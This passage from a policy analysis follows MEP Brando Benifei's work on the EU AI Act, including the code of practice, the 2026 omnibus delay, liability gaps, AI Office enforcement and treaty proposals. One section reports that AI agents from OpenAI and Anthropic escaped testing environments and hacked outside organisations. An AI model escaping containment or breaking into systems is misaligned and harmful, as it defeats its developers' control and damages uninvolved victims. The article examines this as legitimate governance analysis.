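The drafters have a better defence than the letter suggests, because Article 3(65) begins by limiting systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The signatories quoted only a later part of the definition. A small, old model can discriminate against job applicants but probably cannot give a novice useful help with a biological weapon. On this reading, the extra duties exist for dangers that appear as models become more capable, while other parts of the Act, such as the high-risk rules for hiring tools, deal with bias. A short list of risks also lets companies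 and the AI Office concentrate on those they have some idea how to test for.

Companies had been making the practical objection more bluntly since before the third draft. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan of Meta said the code would impose "unworkable and technically infeasible requirements", and Google's Kent Walker called it a "step in the wrong direction", according to GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*.

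However, Recital 110 explicitly mentions bias, discrimination and harm to democratic processes, so it is hard to argue that lawmakers meant to leave them out. A very capable model may also be used in thousands of products and repeat the same bias in all of them, unlike a small model used in one office. Taken together, the passages allow a provider to conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, but the letter was right that the provider must first assess that risk.

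### The final code of July 2025

Benifei and other former negotiators met the AI Office's experts on the day they sent the letter. He told Meyer afterwards that there was "space for improvement". Marietje Schaake, a former member of Parliament who was helping to draft the code, welcomed the letter's suggestions on the code's wording. The Commission withheld judgment until it had a final text.

In an interview cited in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025), he also criticised the third draft on copyright and on the sharing of technical and security information. He asked for a substantial revision in a committee debate on 28 April, according to *Brando Benifei believes that the Commission is not respecting the legislator’s wishes* (Szczepanski, 2025). The Commission had planned to publish the code on 2 May but missed the date amid criticism and heavy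 lobbying by the large technology companies.

The experts delivered the final version on 10 July. It partly addressed the main objection in the March letter. Every provider that signs the safety chapter must treat four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider wider categories, including fundamental rights and society as a whole, and identify any other systemic risks their model could pose. The examples include discrimination and risks to democratic processes. The code therefore once again requires providers to consider these risks, but each provider decides whether they are systemic in its case.

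The working group had asked for independent assessment, and the code requires outside evaluators to test the strongest models unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Parliament's research service counts 40 measures in the code, five of them on copyright (EPRS, 2025). Signatories promise, among other things, not to get around paywalls and to keep their web crawlers away from known piracy sites.

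Benifei got the least of what he wanted on transparency. Providers must give the authorities much of their documentation only on request, and must publish a summary of their safety work only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. On 9 July, the day before the code was published, a cross-party group of members sent the Commission written questions protesting against the "last-minute removal" of public transparency and the weakening of risk assessment (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*). The group included Benifei and McNamara (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). In a repeat of the July 2024 dispute, the members asked how the Commission could defend due process when most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft and Parliament had not been consulted.

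On 16 July, a week after those questions, the two co-chairs endorsed the code. MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025) quotes them calling it a "compromise that retains core protections", and Agence Europe's *MEPs Benifei and McNamara welcome “first level of protection”* quotes their statement calling it a "necessary first layer of protection". They acknowledged the lobbying, time pressure and geopolitical tension, but thought the drafters had still balanced the concerns of industry and civil society. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* adds that they urged every provider to sign the whole code and implement it, and asked the Commission and the governments to resist any attempt to dilute it.

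This was a sharp change from the protest of the week before and from the March letter's call to reject a bad code. Timing probably explains much of the change, because the duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August. Without a code, the Commission would have had to write common rules itself or let companies decide for themselves how to comply. Benifei also used the text's weakness as an argument for signing it. He told Andrews that because providers had "obtained important concessions", there was "no excuse not to uphold the Code".

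The industry did not see the code as a concession. Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said in a press release that it was still too prescriptive and went beyond the Act, and that its rules on copyright complaints had worsened. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the code on 1 August.

### Pressure from the United States

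The code was still being drafted when the new Trump administration began attacking European technology law. At the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said it would be a "terrible mistake" for governments to regulate American technology companies more strictly. The third draft of the code appeared a month later. Benifei told Meyer that he thought there was pressure from the United States, and that it would be "very naive" to expect concessions to satisfy the administration, "because it would never be enough". In the interview that De La Feld cites, he said he feared the Commission might give in to the American political line.

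He offered no evidence that the speech had changed the draft, and the drafters had other reasons for a shorter list. Virkkunen had insisted that the EU applies its technology rules equally to companies from every country, and Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said Europe could not trade away human rights or democracy to please Washington. But Benifei's prediction does not depend on proving a link, because if the administration objected to regulating American companies at all, a somewhat shorter list of risks was unlikely to change its mind.

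Benifei also pursued the subject as chair of Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States, which maintains contact with members of Congress but cannot negotiate for the EU. On a visit to Washington in September 2025, he presented the Act as a set of conditions for selling a product in Europe that apply equally to American, Chinese, Japanese and European developers, and denied that it was protectionist. He also said that it "regulates the developers everywhere in the world", according to a press release by his hosts, RegulatingAI (2025). That claim is unlikely to reassure anyone who agreed with Vance, and it is too broad, because the Act has little effect on developers that stay out of the European market.

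In Washington, Benifei accepted that rules may have an economic cost and said it was worth it. "I’m happy as a European to be less competitive on something", he said, if Europe could keep certain goods and values in return. In 2024, he had blamed Europe's lag on causes older than the Act.

### The AI Office's independence and staff

Benifei's acceptance of the code was conditional on its enforcement. He told Andrews that the credibility of the whole framework now depended on whether the AI Office could provide "robust oversight" and "real consequences for non-compliance". Parliament had asked for an independent body in 2023, but the office sits inside the Commission. In his 2025 essay on the negotiations, Benifei described this arrangement as part of the compromise and "a first step" towards truly integrated governance, and called for adequate resources for the authorities that apply the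 Act.

The campaign for signatures showed why independence matters, because the Commission needed the companies it was going to regulate to sign its code. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* said officials had offered providers a grace period in private meetings and admitted it only after the press found out.

The AI Office's staff hardly grew between April 2025 and 2026, although the office took on the rules for general-purpose models in that time. De La Feld put the office at about 140 people in April 2025, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. In 2026 Virkkunen said it had "more than 140", with over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

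Italy's 2025 AI law made two existing government agencies, one for digital administration and one for cybersecurity, the national AI authorities. Deputati PD, the lower-house group of Benifei's Democratic Party, objected that a government agency should not manage AI, whoever is prime minister, and called for a single independent authority. The agencies will have to supervise public bodies that use AI while answering to the same government.

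## Delay, liability and loss of control, November 2025 to December 2026

Italy had at least named its authorities. Many other governments were late, and so were the technical standards that companies needed, which gave supporters of a delay their best argument. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* that in the autumn of 2025 Virkkunen still wanted to keep the original dates and have the standards and authorities ready in time, while the Commission was already considering a way to "stop the clock". On 19 November the Commission proposed a delay.

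### The AI omnibus

The delay came in a package of amendments known as the AI omnibus. In its proposal, which the Council of the EU circulated, the Commission said it had consulted the public, a panel of small firms and companies with experience of the Act. It concluded that practical problems could endanger the start of central provisions. Under its plan, the high-risk rules would apply some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than two fixed dates. Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and kept the dates. Their deal of May 2026 moved the start of the rules as follows:

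- for systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027;
- for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect. The European Parliament approved a ban on AI tools that make sexual deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and systems sold without reasonable safeguards against it. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

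Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, and McNamara, Benifei's co-chair in the working group, led Parliament's work on the package as co-rapporteurs. Like the industry, they argued mainly that the standards were not ready. The Act's requirements are general. For example, a high-risk system must be accurate to an "appropriate" level. Standards turn such phrases into tests, and authorities presume that a company which follows an official standard complies with the law. Without standards, each company has to guess how to comply, and small companies are the least able to absorb the consequences of a wrong guess.

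A colleague of Axel Voss told Tech Policy Press that nobody could realistically prepare the standards, the national authorities and the companies' procedures in one or two years. He added that people had often dismissed this warning during the negotiations. That criticism applies to Benifei too, since he had wanted some rules to take effect even sooner.

Under the omnibus, people who apply for a job or a loan will wait 16 months longer for protections that Parliament had already voted for, and companies that had prepared for August 2026 gained nothing from the delay. The fixed dates make planning easier than the Commission's conditional ones would have. But if the standards are late again, supporters of a delay will make the same argument in 2027.

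The new omnibus ban was closer to Benifei's concerns. The 2024 law required people to label deepfakes but did not forbid any tool for making them. In June 2026 he warned that deepfakes used for disinformation were a risk to democracy, and called for an EU app to let citizens take part in decisions, according to Italpress' *IA, Benifei "Rischi per democrazia, serve app Ue per partecipazione cittadini* (2026). The ban deals with sexual abuse, so political deepfakes still fall mainly under the labelling rules.

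### The AI Liability Directive

Benifei also complained about the Commission's decision to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022 to make it easier to claim damages for harm caused by AI. The Commission announced the decision in February 2025, only days after Voss, who was guiding the proposal through Parliament, had published a timetable that ran into 2026. Benifei and Voss raised the matter in a joint letter. They had disagreed about how strict the AI Act should be, but someone who wants fewer rules in advance can still want companies to pay for the damage they do.

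In *Europe dials back AI rules and officials deny U.S. influence*, Gülen (2025) reports that Virkkunen said the withdrawal would help competitiveness by cutting red tape, and that EU officials denied the Trump administration had pushed them into it. Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism* describes how the Legal Affairs Committee later questioned her at length. The Computer & Communications Industry Association welcomed the withdrawal, but a critic quoted by Sifted replied that start-ups would now face "27 different national legal systems".

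The directive would have kept the rule, found in most EU countries, that a victim who sues outside a contract has to prove that the other side was at fault and that the fault caused the damage. It would have made this easier to prove in two ways. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. And if the victim showed that the company had broken a relevant duty, and that this had probably influenced what the system did, the court could have presumed a causal link between the breach and what the system did. The company could then have tried to disprove that link.

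Benifei argues for such rules on the grounds that the AI Act can punish a company without compensating anyone, according to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Fines go to the public purse, and victims still have to prove fault and causation, which is hardest when a system has made its own decisions. CEPA, a think tank, attributes this difficulty to victims' lack of access to the logs, the model's documentation and the choices made in training. It adds that a start-up that adapts someone else's model may have to accept contract terms that make it liable for the harm. Benifei had wanted to protect such start-ups when he argued for rules on the models themselves.

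### A break-in during an internal test

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made the argument more concrete. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing, according to Fortune (2026). In a future incident, an agent could escape a developer's internal test, break into the servers of a small European software firm and shut down its business for a week.

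The AI Act may not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". A Commission official replied that the AI Office would not police tests, but could act once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Both spoke to Euronews, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports their comments. The Commission compared such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

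The Act's wording partly supports both sides. Article 2 excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, but the Act uses that term for planned trials, so an accidental escape does not fit it easily. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from "the development" of those models as well as from their sale or use. That helps the Commission if the agent ran on a model already on sale. If the model was unreleased, Scannell's reading looks stronger, though no court has ruled on it. The software firm has little to gain either way, since even a successful prosecution under the Act would not compensate it for its lost week.

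The revised Product Liability Directive does compensate victims, and does not require them to prove fault. It counts software as a product, and in complicated cases it lets a court order the disclosure of evidence and presume that a product was defective. For consumers this answers a good part of Benifei's objection. But it would not help the software firm, for several reasons:

- only natural persons can claim, so a company cannot;
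- it does not cover data or property used only for professional purposes;
- the developer must have put the product on the market or into service, which it may not have done with a system still under test.

The new rules also exclude the incidents of summer 2026. Agent Liability EU, a website on the subject, notes that the rules cover only products marketed after 9 December 2026. Even some harmed individuals fall outside the directive. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, gives the examples of a hiring tool that discriminates and a text generator that defames someone, neither of which need cause injury or property damage.

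That leaves national law, under which the software firm would have to show that the developer had contained the agent carelessly and that this carelessness let the agent in. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed what had happened, so the developers were easy to identify, but a victim of an unreported escape might never learn whose agent it was.

Benifei is therefore right about the gap, but the withdrawn directive would have closed only part of it. Its right to evidence would have applied to high-risk systems, and an experimental agent is probably not one. For other systems, the presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively hard to prove. A law written for this case would have to cover testing explicitly. Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens wants a liability act that includes testing and development, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash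 over AI liability rules*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

### The Commission's and Kokalari's replies

Parliament argued about these issues on 22 October 2026, in a debate officially about global rules for AI. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, said the Commission had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance by the Council". He did not expect the governments and Parliament to agree soon, Soares reports, and he pointed out that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

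That is a fair account of the politics, since a directive needs the governments' consent. In 2025 Virkkunen had given a different reason, red tape. Síkela spoke of "certain aspects", and so conceded that others remain.

Kokalari objected to the whole idea. She said the Greens and Socialists seemed to be living on "a completely different planet", and that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which were not yet in force. She thought it more urgent that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones. It is usually sensible to see how existing rules work before adding more, but the argument is weaker here because Kokalari had just led the work on postponing many of those rules, and because none of them provides for compensation even when they apply in full.

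Liability rules would not necessarily cost European companies more than their rivals, because they would also bind American developers whose systems cause harm in Europe. A European start-up could be the victim as easily as the defendant, but it would still have to insure itself against claims, and Benifei's side has not estimated the cost.

### The AI Office starts to enforce

The omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, so the AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026, days after Anthropic's disclosure. Until then, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, it could only engage with providers informally. The EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. The office can now compel such access and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. Elisabetta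 Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be fined just for refusing a request, giving a misleading answer or blocking an evaluation.

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, Reuters). Risto Uuk told Jahangir that the first formal requests for information went out about three weeks after the powers began, and that Meta had also received one. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

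On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of the Act's scientific panel of independent experts to discuss models that had escaped control. The experts told Virkkunen that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, so the dispute over Article 2 could decide the Act's first big case.

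Virkkunen maintained throughout that the existing law could deal with rogue systems. Benifei and Voss disagreed, and Uuk names both among the members who said the incidents had exposed gaps in the law. Voss also attacked its enforcement, saying that companies were not doing enough to keep control of their models. In his own interview with Jahangir, Benifei pressed for liability rules and discussed how to divide responsibility between those who build a model and those who adapt or use it. Liability rules complement regulation because they let victims sue when a regulator is slow or has no jurisdiction.

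### From "apocalyptic scenarios" to "loss of control"

Benifei had not always ranked these dangers so highly. In July 2023 a journalist asked him whether he shared Altman's fear that AI posed a risk of extinction. *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'* (Vanham and Gordon, 2023) reports his answer that such risks "are there" and "should not be underestimated but not over-debated either". Pressed further, he said, "Reality is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios." He disliked the debate if it distracted from what consumers were facing, and gave biometric cameras, predictive policing, deepfakes and biased hiring as examples of what the law was meant to address.

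Benifei sounded more alarmed on 15 September 2026. In a three-minute television interview, Euronews' *EU has 'the power' to lead on 'global treaty on AI'* (2026), he said citizens "need to be worried" about AI and warned of "real risks" such as the "loss of control".

Benifei's position changed less than the two sets of quotations suggest. He did not deny the extreme risks in 2023, and a few months later he was fighting for binding duties on the most powerful models. Loss of control is also a much broader danger than extinction, since it includes cases where an agent breaks into a company and nobody dies. Such incidents had happened several times by September 2026, so raising them fitted his 2023 view that politics should deal with "what happens today". His priorities clearly did change. In 2023 he treated talk of catastrophe as a possible distraction, and three years later he was raising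 a related danger himself and telling the public to worry about it.

Benifei kept raising his older concerns. He warned about deepfakes and democracy only three months before he warned about loss of control. A week after the Euronews interview, he called for rules on AI and specific training for the people who work with it, according to Zazoom's *Benifei Pd* (2026).

### A global treaty and AI in trade

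In the same Euronews interview, Benifei said the EU had "the power" to lead on a "global treaty on AI". Market access gives the EU some influence over foreign companies, but less over models they test or use only in their own countries. A treaty could cover those models too, which matters because the agents that escaped in 2026 were being tested at the time.

Other members of Parliament had similar ideas. In the October debate, Soares reports, the Green member Sergey Lagodinsky proposed a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that would bind both the United States and China. Voss wanted compulsory testing before release and international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. McNamara said Europe would have to talk to China as well as to its "sometimes allies" in Washington. Benifei's fellow Socialist Alex Agius Saliba asked for a global forum and cited the AI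 Act as proof that the EU could lead.

The US government is the obvious obstacle. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax" and that his administration opposes international regulation. Finland and Norway have nevertheless led an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, with 20 other signatories and the EU's backing. Such a body could gather evidence and set an example, but it would need American consent to inspect an American laboratory, and Benifei has not explained how the EU would obtain that.

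Kokalari answered that a continent that wants to shape the world's rules must also lead in building AI. She overstates this, because the EU's market gives it influence even without a leading developer. But the omnibus has made the Act a less convincing model for other countries, which can now point out that Europe found the high-risk rules too hard to apply on time.

Trade policy offers a slower route. In May 2026 Parliament voted 527 to 62, with 59 abstentions, to adopt a resolution on AI and trade that Benifei had drafted. The resolution does not bind the Commission, which negotiates the EU's trade agreements. But most of these need Parliament's consent, so the Commission has some reason to listen to a majority of that size.

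### The workplace directive

Since March 2024 Benifei has also asked for a separate directive on AI at work. The AI Act is mostly a product safety law. His group wanted it to make employers involve trade unions, but the final Act only requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system. That duty is one of the high-risk rules, so the omnibus has postponed it to December 2027 too.

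A 2024 directive on platform work sets a precedent for going further. It restricts automated management and requires a human to make decisions such as dismissal, but it protects only people who work through platforms, such as delivery riders. No equivalent EU law protects warehouse workers when similar software sets their shifts and targets.

In December 2025, Parliament formally asked the Commission to propose rules on managing workers by algorithm. The Commission must give reasons if it refuses, but Parliament cannot write the bill itself. The Commission's 2026 programme scheduled a Quality Jobs Act, which could include such rules, for the end of the year. Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on any proposal, and governments would normally have about two more years to write a directive into national law.
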